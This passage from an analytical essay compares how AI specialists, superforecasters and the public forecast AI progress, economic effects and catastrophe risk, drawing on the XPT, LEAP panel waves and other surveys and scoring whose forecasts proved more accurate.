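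In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues therefore think the groups hold much the same theory of the labour market but have had different experiences of AI. At least for jobs, this counts somewhat against the idea that insiders have absorbed a peculiar theory through their work.

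Staff may have learned early from those experiences what everyone else will learn later, or they may be generalising from a workplace where AI is unusually useful. Selection is also likely, since people who expect little from AI have less reason to apply to Anthropic. Comparing new recruits with long-serving staff in the same jobs would have helped to separate selection from the effects of experience. If the recruits arrived with equally high expectations, that would point to selection.

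### Experts and generalists outside AI

The best-known evidence that immersion can harm judgment comes from political forecasting. For his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock collected forecasts over about two decades from 284 people who commented or advised on political and economic trends for a living. Specialists were hardly more accurate on their own subjects than experts forecasting outside their fields.

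Tetlock found larger differences between styles of thinking. Using terms from an essay by Isaiah Berlin, he divided the experts into "hedgehogs", who explain the world through one big theory, and "foxes", who combine many ideas and are quicker to doubt themselves. The foxes were more accurate. They forecast slightly better within their own field than outside it, whereas the hedgehogs forecast worse. Hedgehogs making long-range forecasts in their own field were among the least accurate.

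This may be because detailed knowledge gives people more material to defend a theory they already hold. AI specialists may be at particular risk, because the most important AI questions are long-range and many people in the field have a strong theory about them. But a sceptic who explains every AI advance as more hype is also a hedgehog, and Tetlock's results are a reason to distrust attachment to any single theory. Specialists have also erred in both directions. They have been too optimistic about some climate technologies, while AI researchers were far too cautious about AI's progress in mathematics.

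Tetlock's study also leaves the question of cause open, because it compared different kinds of expert and did not measure people before and after they became experts. People with one big idea may become pundits because of it, just as people with high estimates of AI risk may become safety researchers.

People who claim that skilled generalists beat experts usually cite the Good Judgment Project, the team that Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led in the IARPA tournament. *Superforecasting* (2015), by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, repeats a newspaper report that superforecasters were about 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts who could read secret material. If the comparison were fair, it would suggest that inside knowledge helps surprisingly little.

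Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin dispute this in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022). The project combined its forecasters' probabilities with an algorithm that gave some people more weight and moved the result closer to 0% or 100%. The analysts' forecasts came from a prediction market, where participants trade on outcomes and the price serves as the group's forecast. When the project's own forecasters used a prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts, so part of the project's lead came from a better way of combining answers.

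To see how much the method of combining forecasts can matter, suppose two groups both have an average forecast of 70% for an event that then happens. An organiser who leaves the first group's figure alone gets a Brier score of 0.09. One who moves the second group's figure to 85%, on the grounds that averages tend to be too cautious, gets 0.0225. The second group appears four times as accurate although its members knew no more. (Had the event not happened, the adjustment would have made its score worse.)

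A tie would still be impressive for generalists without access to secrets. It would support the claim that good forecasters can match insiders on short-range geopolitical questions, but not the stronger claim that expertise makes people worse forecasters.

Even this may not carry over to AI. Most educated adults have followed politics for years, and past wars and elections provide base rates for new ones. AI has fewer precedents and takes more technical knowledge to follow, which should give specialists a bigger advantage. But a forecast of extinction from AI depends partly on how governments and armies would respond, which AI researchers have no special training in predicting.

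### Following people into the field

A study that separated the causes would have to begin before people chose their careers. Researchers could recruit several thousand students in computer science, economics and biology, and ask them each year for their estimates about AI, nuclear war and disease. Comparing the first answers of students who later went into AI with those of students who didn't would measure selection, and comparing how their answers changed afterward would give an idea of the work's effect.

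Changes in AI researchers' estimates would need to be compared with changes in other people's, since everyone's views shift as the technology improves. Suppose students who went into AI research moved from 2% to 3% over five years, while students who also started at 2% but took other jobs reached 2.6%. The AI work would then account for about 0.4 points of the rise, and events visible to everyone would account for the rest.

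People who start with the same estimate may still differ in ways that affect how their views change. Studying applicants to AI safety fellowships could reduce this problem, because the fellowships reject many people who wanted the same career as those they accept. Organisers could choose by lottery among applicants they judged equally good, then survey both winners and losers for several years. Smaller experiments are easier to run. Field randomly assigned his respondents to read one of four passages about AI, three of them warnings about advanced technology and one a news article that didn't mention extinction. But reading a passage takes only a few minutes, so this is a weak test of immersion, which is supposed to work over years.

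The students who went into other fields would provide a useful check. If working on a risk generally raises people's estimates of it, those who went to work on pandemics should come to rate pandemics as more dangerous, and those who joined nuclear policy institutes should do the same for nuclear war. In the XPT, nuclear specialists were no more worried about a nuclear catastrophe than experts in other fields, which is weak evidence against such a general effect.

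To tell learning from immersion, the researchers would also have to ask questions that resolve within a year or two. If new AI specialists became more confident in rapid progress and their forecasts became more accurate, they would have learned something, but if their accuracy fell, immersion would be the better explanation. This test would work for questions about benchmarks, investment or the use of AI at work, but much less well for extinction, where the study could show that a job had changed someone's estimate but not whether the new estimate was closer to the truth.

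## Did the gap last into 2026?

LEAP has surveyed the same people repeatedly since June 2025. Between that summer and spring 2026, the gap between experts and superforecasters over AI's likely impact by 2040 roughly halved. On several questions about the pace of progress, the superforecasters expected faster change than the experts did. LEAP can't show whether working on AI raised the experts' estimates, because it began long after they had chosen their careers.

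The XPT's gap may still exist. It concerned catastrophe and extinction, while most of LEAP's questions are about AI's capabilities, adoption and economic effects.

### How LEAP's surveys work

Each LEAP survey, or wave, has a theme, such as science, robotics or security. The panel has 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public, but not everyone answers every wave. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), for example, summarises answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 industry staff, 60 economists and 97 policy researchers.

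For some questions, panelists estimate the probability of an event or the year it will happen. For others, they estimate a number, giving a range as well as a best guess. In late 2025, the median expert saw a 25% chance that leading AI companies would be worth $13 million or less per employee in 2026, and a 25% chance of $21 million or more. In a third type of question, panelists divide 100% among several descriptions of the future. Later waves also include conditional forecasts, such as economic growth if AI advances quickly.

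Murphy and colleagues use the ranges to attribute 49% of the variation in expert forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and 51% to disagreement between experts. So a forecaster who knew exactly what the typical expert thought would still know little about what any particular expert thought.

Experts and superforecasters mostly agreed from the start. In the first three waves, the superforecasters expected slightly less progress overall. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports the same result for the fourth wave, in November and December 2025. The median expert expected the world's largest data centres to have a total capacity of 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. The median superforecaster expected 86, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experts expected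 there to be three companies worth $10 billion each with no more than five full-time staff by 2032, while the superforecasters expected this by 2033 and the public by 2031.

### AI on the Technological Richter Scale

The best evidence of a change over time comes from a question that LEAP asked in both its first and eighth waves. Panelists divided their probability among levels of the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster and writer Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. It has ten levels, and most of the panel's probability falls on the upper ones:

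| Level | Silver's description | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Technology of the year | Video recorder |
| 7 | Technology of the decade | Credit cards |
| 8 | Technology of the century | Electricity, cars |
| 9 | Technology of the millennium | Agriculture, printing press |
| 10 | Technology of the epoch | The rise of humans |

Multiplying each level by its probability and adding the results gives a person's expected level. Someone who gives level 7 a 50% chance, level 8 a 30% chance and level 9 a 20% chance has an expected level of 7.7. Among people who answered both times, the Forecasting Research Institute found these averages:

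| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17 of a level. Both groups came to expect more from AI, and the superforecasters' expectations rose about twice as much.

Superforecasters' most common choice for the most likely level also rose. In 2025 it was level 7, alongside credit cards, which 38% of them chose. By spring 2026 it was level 8, alongside electricity, which 43% chose. The share of experts who chose level 8 rose from 38% to 53%.

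By then the two groups' probabilities were nearly the same:

| AI's impact by 2040 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Level 8 | 35% | 34% |
| Level 9 | 24% | 23% |
| Level 10 | 11% | 8.5% |

These averages hide a lot of movement in both directions. Among the experts and superforecasters, 15% raised their expected level by more than one and 11% lowered it by more than one. The superforecasters' average comes from at most 60 people. If ten of them had each gone up by one more level, the remaining gap would have disappeared, so its exact size doesn't mean much.

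It is also hard to judge how large a gap of 0.17 is. Averaging the levels treats the step from credit cards to electricity as equal to the step from agriculture to the rise of humans, which is hard to defend as a measure of impact. A person who moves 10 percentage points of probability from level 8 to level 10 raises her average by 0.2, as much as the experts' average rose in nine months. That could be a very large change in her view of the future or a small adjustment to an outcome she still considers unlikely.

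### Dates for AI milestones

The eighth wave, in April and May 2026, also included questions about when AI would reach certain milestones. One question used METR's "time horizon", which measures the difficulty of a software task by how long it takes a human expert. Panelists forecast when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

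The experts' 2030 date for eight hours is hard to reconcile with their other answers. When the survey began, the best measured time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling about every seven months. At that pace, AI would reach eight hours in the second half of 2027. The superforecasters' answers, 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 and eight hours in 2028, imply much less of a slowdown. Some experts may have had a reason to expect progress to stall after 2026, while others may have followed the recent trend for the near-term question and been generally cautious on the later one.

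The groups were closer on AGI. LEAP defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The question resolves when more than half of LEAP's panelists agree that such a system exists. Both groups gave a median 80% chance of this before 2100. If it happens by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

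Those dates leave out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. An expert who held all the median views would give AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 (80% × 50%) and a 50% chance by about 2057. The three-year difference between the groups is also much smaller than the experts' uncertainty. The median expert gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 25% chance of it coming after 2065, assuming it comes this century.

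In an earlier wave, the superforecasters also gave the earliest date for AI to beat superforecasters. The question concerned ForecastBench, which compares AI systems' accuracy with superforecasters' 2024 results. The superforecasters' median was 2028, the experts' 2030 and the public's 2033. The institute's blog post called superforecasters "the most bullish group" on automated forecasting.

In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment objects that this summary left out the superforecasters' reasons. Many who predicted an early win for AI thought it wouldn't mean much. They noted that the superforecasters' scores came from a single set of questions in 2024, so comparing them with AI scores on new questions required statistical adjustments. Many questions were about weather, sport or financial data, where quick access to data helps more than judgment.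 And with several AI systems tested every two weeks, one might beat the superforecasters' score by luck.

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in playing down a win for machines. The institute also said in its post that the achievement's significance was debated, and the full report set out the objections, so the complaint is about emphasis. But it is a fair warning about dates in general, because people who expect AI to pass a test early may think highly of AI or poorly of the test. Superforecasters are also the specialists on this subject, and their familiarity with forecasting contests may have helped them see how AI could win one.

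In July, the institute announced that AI systems had probably matched skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). Good Judgment replied in *Not So Fast* that nobody had checked whether the leading systems were making their own forecasts or mostly combining market prices.

### The three-scenario question

LEAP's first wave also asked how far AI would have advanced by the end of 2030, using three scenarios:

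- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It can write literature reviews as well as a good PhD student and do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, household robots wash dishes as fast as people, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
- In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and can finish years of research in months or days.

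All three scenarios describe what AI could do roughly as cheaply and reliably as people, regardless of how widely it is used. Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

Critics objected that even the slow scenario required a lot of progress and that panelists could not choose anything slower. It included, for example, household robots that make coffee and load a dishwasher. A LEAP co-author replied that panelists only had to pick the scenario that best matched their view, so "slow" included anything slower. He added that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived.

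By August 2026, the slow scenario looked too slow in at least one respect. In that scenario, AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, but by then de Neufville was writing that language models could solve important open problems in mathematics.

A second objection was more damaging. The survey asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario in 2030, not how probable each scenario was. An expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" should answer 23%. An expert who thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will should give the same answer, even though only the first is sure that most of the panel will reject the rapid scenario.

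The institute accepted this point and changed its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". The author who replied to the critics still thought the answers worked as rough probabilities, because a large panel's later verdict should be close to the truth. Asking about a vote also gave the organisers a definite outcome to score.

The problem affects the comparison between experts and superforecasters less than it affects the figures, because both groups answered the same question. It could still distort the comparison if one group thought about votes and the other about probabilities.

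*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a separate study, used the same three scenarios. It ran from October 2025 to February 2026 with 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Participants judged which scenario a panel of experts would consider the best match. The Forecasting Research Institute's shorter account of the study, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), gives the average combined probability of moderate or rapid progress as 62% for AI experts, 61% for economists, 59% for the public and 55% for superforecasters.

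The generalists were again a little more cautious, but the seven-point gap was small compared with the disagreement among AI experts. A quarter of the AI experts gave the slow scenario a 16.5% chance or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more.

### How much rapid progress would change

The groups disagree more about what very capable AI would do to the economy. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked for forecasts of annual US economic growth in the late 2040s, first overall and then assuming the rapid scenario comes true by 2030.

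| Median forecast of growth, 2045–2049 | Overall | If AI progress is rapid | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3 |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 1.7 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.5 |
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0 |

News of rapid AI progress would thus change AI experts' growth forecasts more than superforecasters' or economists'. The size of this change is close to weight in the sense of informativeness, but it leaves out how likely each group thinks rapid progress is.

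In the rapid scenario, AI experts and superforecasters had the same median forecast for the late 2020s, 3.7%, and differed only for later years. That later gap is uncertain because it comes from fewer than 50 AI experts and 35 superforecasters, and the middle half of the AI experts' forecasts ranged from 3.1% to 10%. But the same pattern appears in LEAP's larger panel, where industry and policy experts gave a median forecast of 6% for 2050 in the rapid scenario and superforecasters gave 3.4%. In the slow scenario, the two groups differed by only 0.1 percentage points.

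Forecasts of the share of adults who have or want a job follow the same pattern. In the separate study, assuming rapid progress lowered the AI experts' median for 2050 by 6 points, from 60% to 54%. It lowered the superforecasters' by 3.6 points, from 58.2% to 54.6%, and the economists' by 3.3. But the superforecasters expected a larger fall in white-collar jobs than the AI experts did. In the rapid scenario, they thought these jobs would fall from about 20% of the labour force to 16% by 2050, while the AI experts said 18%.

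People can disagree about economic growth because they disagree about how likely rapid AI progress is or about how much it would affect growth. Suppose two people agree that growth would be 5% with rapid AI progress and 2% without it. If one gives rapid progress a 50% chance and the other 10%, their overall forecasts are 3.5% and 2.3%. Now suppose both give rapid progress a 30% chance and expect 2% growth without it, but one expects 8% growth with it and the other 3%. Their overall forecasts are then 3.8% and 2.3%.

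Karger, Kuusela and colleagues broke down the variation in long-range forecasts and found that experts disagreed mostly about the effects of AI advances rather than their timing. That may explain how superforecasters and AI experts can give similar dates for AI milestones and still expect different things to follow.

A gap also remains in health forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers LEAP's tenth wave, from June and July 2026. Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The median expert expected 1.65 million deaths from these diseases in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. Superforecasters also expected fewer deaths with faster progress, but the difference was smaller. Many forecasters thought poverty and weak health systems, rather than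 a lack of treatments, would keep deaths high.

The groups agreed on some questions in that wave. Both put the average value of AI access to US chatbot users at about $450 a month in 2026, rising to $1,500 in 2030 if progress is rapid. Nearly everyone also expected global life satisfaction to stay about the same, however fast AI improves.

Superforecasters were more worried than experts about some kinds of harm. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which covers the ninth wave, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave 62% and the public 35%. Respondents most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

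Yet superforecasters were also more hopeful about AI overall. In the eighth wave, 69.8% of them expected it to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public. About half of superforecasters thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, while about two-thirds of experts did.

These views are compatible, because someone can expect serious accidents and still think that people will fix the problems and be better off overall. In the XPT, too, superforecasters' forecasts were much closer to experts' on smaller disasters than on the worst ones.

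### Economists, industry staff and computer scientists

In LEAP's first three waves, Murphy and colleagues found only small differences among computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, and these were rarely statistically significant. They found little evidence for the common assumptions that economists doubt AI's potential and that AI companies' staff exaggerate it.

Of 408 comparisons between two kinds of expert, 32 were significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about 20. The excess would be hard to explain by chance if the comparisons were independent, but each group's answers appear in many of them. Real differences between groups of 60 to 120 people can also go undetected.

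Forecasts differ more by profession when respondents are asked to assume rapid progress. Under that assumption, LEAP's median economist expected 4% growth in 2050, the median computer scientist 5.5%, and the median expert from industry or policy 6%. The superforecasters expected 3.4%, so economists were closer to them than to the other experts. On this question, the divide is mostly between people who work on AI and people who don't. LEAP counts economists as AI experts, which makes the gap between experts and superforecasters look smaller.

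The economists told Karger, Kuusela and colleagues that electricity, cars and personal computers had taken decades to raise productivity, and that shortages of energy, chips and data centres would limit how fast AI could spread, which may explain their caution. Superforecasters, who tend to start from base rates, may find the historical precedents persuasive too. AI experts may think the precedents don't apply to a technology that can do research, and we can't tell from the forecasts alone who is right.

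The widest divide among specialists may be between LEAP's experts and the people who run the leading AI companies. Murphy and colleagues note that the heads of these companies have predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, much earlier than most of the panel expected. Only 20 of LEAP's 76 industry respondents worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so the similarity between industry staff and economists may not extend to staff at the leading companies. Chief executives make their predictions in public, often while raising money, and might answer differently in an anonymous survey with prizes for accuracy.

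### Why the gap shrank

The simplest explanation for the gap narrowing between 2025 and 2026 is that forecasters saw new evidence. AI improved a great deal in those nine months, which gave the people who had expected less from it more reason to change their minds. The comparison uses the same individuals in both waves, so a change in who took part can't explain the narrowing.

The superforecasters may also have seen the experts' forecasts and moved towards them. The institute published results from the first three waves in November 2025, five months before it repeated the question. But XPT participants read one another's forecasts for months and hardly changed their own, so seeing the forecasts is unlikely to explain the shift by itself.

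LEAP's superforecasters are also becoming less typical of generalists. By the eighth wave, they had answered surveys about AI for most of a year, usually spending longer on each one than the experts did. If immersion in a subject raises people's estimates, it could have raised theirs. It is less likely to be the main cause, because members of the public also took repeated surveys and their average rose by only 0.07 of a level, though they may have put less thought into their answers.

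The contrast between the XPT's eightfold gap on extinction and LEAP's near-agreement has other causes. The two projects asked different groups of people about different things. LEAP has ten times as many experts as the XPT had AI specialists, and most of LEAP's experts do not work on existential risk.

The change of subject from existential risk to AI progress probably matters even more. The two sides in the 2023 adversarial collaboration disagreed about existential risk but already largely agreed about what AI would be able to do. We should therefore expect LEAP's early agreement on progress even if superforecasters and AI safety specialists disagree about extinction as much as before.

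LEAP's ninth wave comes closest to repeating the XPT, with a question about AI-caused catastrophe that used the same threshold as in 2022. The median expert gave a 2% chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. An expert who gave both of these figures, and a figure between them for moderate progress, would have an overall estimate between 2% and 10%. In the XPT, AI specialists gave 12% and superforecasters gave 2.13%. A broader choice of experts could therefore have narrowed the gap even if no one changed their mind.

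The experts in that wave still ranked AI very high among dangers if progress is rapid. In that case, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI, compared with roughly 30% if progress is slow. Superforecasters also answered the catastrophe questions, but the institute's summary gives only the experts' medians, so it is unclear whether the two groups have moved closer on the kind of risk that divided them most in 2022.

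## Whose forecasts about AI proved closer to the truth?

AI specialists have mostly forecast AI's abilities more accurately than superforecasters have, though both groups underestimated progress. The clearest evidence comes from the XPT, where 38 questions had known answers by mid-2025. On four of these questions, which were about AI's abilities, specialists had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for superforecasters.

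Three of the four questions concerned benchmarks, sets of problems that developers use to compare AI systems. The other asked when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute gives these figures:

| Result | What it tests | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | Problems from school mathematics contests | 21.4% | 9.3% |
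| MMLU score | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law and physics | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | Multiple-choice questions about passages thousands of words long | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | Six very hard problems that require written proofs | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Neither group did well. If we treat each figure as the forecast probability of an event that then happened, the specialists' average Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

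The specialists gave each of the four results between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, multiplying the four ratios would favour the specialists by about 65 to 1. But all four resulted from rapid improvement in language models. If we count them as a single surprise, they favour the specialists by about 2.5 to 1. The XPT also had only 32 AI specialists, which Murphy and colleagues call a small sample.

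The Olympiad result is weaker evidence than the others. The question asked in which year AI would succeed, so the organisers could score it in 2025 only because AI had already done so. Without this question, the averages are 30% for specialists and 12% for superforecasters, so the specialists' advantage stays about the same.

### The same optimism about climate technology

In climate technology, too, specialists expected more from their own field than superforecasters did. This time they were further from the truth.

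| Result in 2024 | Specialists' median | Superforecasters' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, in millions of tonnes a year | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

Hydrogen cost more than twice what the specialists had forecast. Their forecast for carbon capture was 60 times too high, and the superforecasters' was 32 times too high.

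A tendency among specialists to expect a lot from their own field could therefore explain both sets of results. It would have made the AI specialists more accurate, because AI improved faster than almost anyone expected, and the climate specialists less accurate, because their technologies fell short. The AI specialists may still have understood something that the superforecasters missed, but a comparison of two fields can't distinguish that from luck in their choice of field.

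### Why overall accuracy was about equal

*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute's report on the results, found that superforecasters and specialists were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles. The difference was not statistically significant.

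The institute scored specialists on questions in their own fields. AI specialists did better than the superforecasters and climate specialists did worse, so these differences would partly cancel out when the fields are combined. Many of the other questions concerned unlikely events, such as the use of nuclear or biological weapons. When such an event doesn't happen, forecasts of 1% and 3% get almost the same score.

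Both groups did much better than the educated members of the public who answered the same questions. The public's average score was 1.82 standard deviations below the median XPT participant's, at about the 3rd percentile.

But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions suited these rules because they concerned improbable events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule must have done badly on the four AI results, since AI had not come close to an Olympiad gold medal in 2022. Yet it scored well overall, so accuracy across a mixed list of questions may reveal little about skill in forecasting AI.

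Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to move a typical participant from the 50th percentile to the 84th. The median may have slightly beaten the no-change rule, but the evidence is weak. It didn't beat the trend.

Pooling forecasts helps when people's errors fall on both sides of the truth. If five people guess 10, 20, 35, 50 and 80 and the answer is 40, they miss by 21 on average, but their median misses by only 5. Pooling can't remove an error that nearly everyone shares. A figure halfway between the two groups' averages on the AI results would be about 17%, worse than the specialists' own. For hydrogen, the halfway figure would be $4.00, worse than the superforecasters' own. In both cases, though, combining the groups would have protected a policymaker from relying entirely on the worse one.

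Much larger samples show the same strengths and weaknesses. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. Overall, events happened about as often as the pooled forecasts implied, but the forecasts were consistently too high or too low in some very important areas.

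### How LEAP's forecasts have done so far

One of LEAP's first questions, in summer 2025, was about FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems that usually take experts hours or days to solve. The table compares the groups' median forecasts with what had happened by autumn 2026.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score by end of 2025 | 31% | Similar to experts | 27% | About 41% |
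| FrontierMath score by end of 2027 | 55% | Similar to experts | 38% | 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath score by end of 2030 | 75% | Similar to experts | 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time, by end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |

The first FrontierMath result was high but not shocking, since the median expert had given a 25% chance of a score above 41.3%. The longer-range forecasts were much less accurate. The median expert gave only a 25% chance of a score above 93% by the end of 2030, and AI passed that score more than four years before then.

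The software forecasts come from a survey that opened on 20 April 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a result of three hours and six minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, more than double the previous best. The experts and superforecasters had thus expected little more from over eight months of progress than METR reported within three weeks. Todd, a LEAP panel member, had predicted six hours by the end of the year and thought in October that this was on track.

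Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. The XPT results support his conclusion about superforecasters, but these LEAP results don't. The superforecasters' FrontierMath forecasts were similar to the experts', and their median for software tasks was slightly higher. Murphy and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two groups on 69% of the forecasts they compared. Where the groups differed, the superforecasters usually expected less progress, but many of those questions won't resolve for years.

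One of Todd's comparisons also seems to use the wrong date. He says he forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, and counts this as a large miss. But LEAP asked about the end of 2025, 2027 and 2030, and wrote the first deadline as 1 January 2026. His 32% was probably for that date, which would make it only about 9 points too low. His forecast of 23% for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, was too low for either date, since AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

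Although Todd's examples are real misses, a tally at this stage will also tend to find more underestimates than overestimates. If someone predicts a score of 75% by 2030 and AI reaches 94% in 2026, we already know the forecast was too low. But if someone predicts 99% by 2030 and progress stalls, we won't know the forecast was too high until 2030.

### Forecasters who expected AI to advance quickly

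A survey that closed at the end of 2025 avoids this problem. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores the forecasts of 421 people, mostly recruited through the newsletter and social media posts of the AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments. About 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. We might expect this group to be especially prone to overweighting AI, since half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that these machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

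| Measure for end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity contest tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
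| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

Their only clear overestimate on benchmarks was for SWE-Bench Verified. They came closer on FrontierMath than LEAP's experts did, despite forecasting earlier. This may be partly because some of them saw a best score of 24%, from OpenAI's o3 model, while LEAP showed its panel a best score of 19%.

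They also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from medium to high, which it did. Many had doubted that AI could give much help to people with only basic scientific training.

The clearest case of overweighting was the respondents' forecast of public concern about AI, which was more than three times too high. Epoch AI's author admits that this looks like the error economists often accuse technologists of, overestimating how much their technology matters to everyone else. But these respondents, who were immersed in AI, also underestimated how fast it would earn money.

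The survey had no panel of superforecasters, so it can't show that the respondents did better than skilled generalists would have. But it is evidence against the idea that people who expect very fast progress must be exaggerating. Todd similarly thinks the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. His rough rule is that what they predicted would happen in six months took six to 18 months. He also cites an estimate that progress has been 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI develops extremely quickly.

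### The missed forecast about mathematics

AI researchers made one of the largest underestimates of AI progress. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, when OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow. Formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

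The researchers' forecasts had not been getting closer to the right answer. VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that in the 2023 survey they expected AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem in 27 years, or about 2050. They expected it to take 22 years to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals. Yet they expected machines to outdo people at every task in 2047, three years before solving the famous problem. These answers don't strictly contradict each other, since people haven't solved most of the famous problems either, but they suggest that respondents hadn't thought much about how the two forecasts were connected.

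Other groups expected a solution sooner. In Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), the median date from only 17 forecasters was December 2035 for AI to independently solve a Millennium Problem and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. LEAP's experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving a problem or substantially helping to solve one by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. If their probability rose steadily during the 2030s, it would pass 50% in about 2037. Superforecasters and the public gave similar probabilities.

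The experts disagreed widely. A quarter gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. In January 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said his company was close to solving one of the problems and might do so within a year and a half. People with high forecasts often cited this statement, while those with low forecasts tended to ignore or dismiss it. Some thought AI would need an entirely new design, because existing systems could only apply known techniques. Hassabis's timing was off by only a few months, although a different company produced the solution.

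Mayland, the superforecaster, gave this statement more weight than anything else in his own forecast. He told the Forecasting Research Institute that he had to judge whether Hassabis was exaggerating. In this case, a generalist did well by deciding which specialist to believe. Mayland's forecast for 2030 was 40%, about twice the median for experts (20.4%) and for superforecasters (20.5%).

LEAP's official scores may not reflect any of this. Because of the Clay Mathematics Institute's two-year wait, even someone who had foreseen the exact date of the solution should have answered close to 0% for 2027. The 2030 question could resolve either way, since the institute took more than seven years to recognise the only earlier solution. A forecaster who badly underestimated AI could therefore still score well.

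### Effects on the economy

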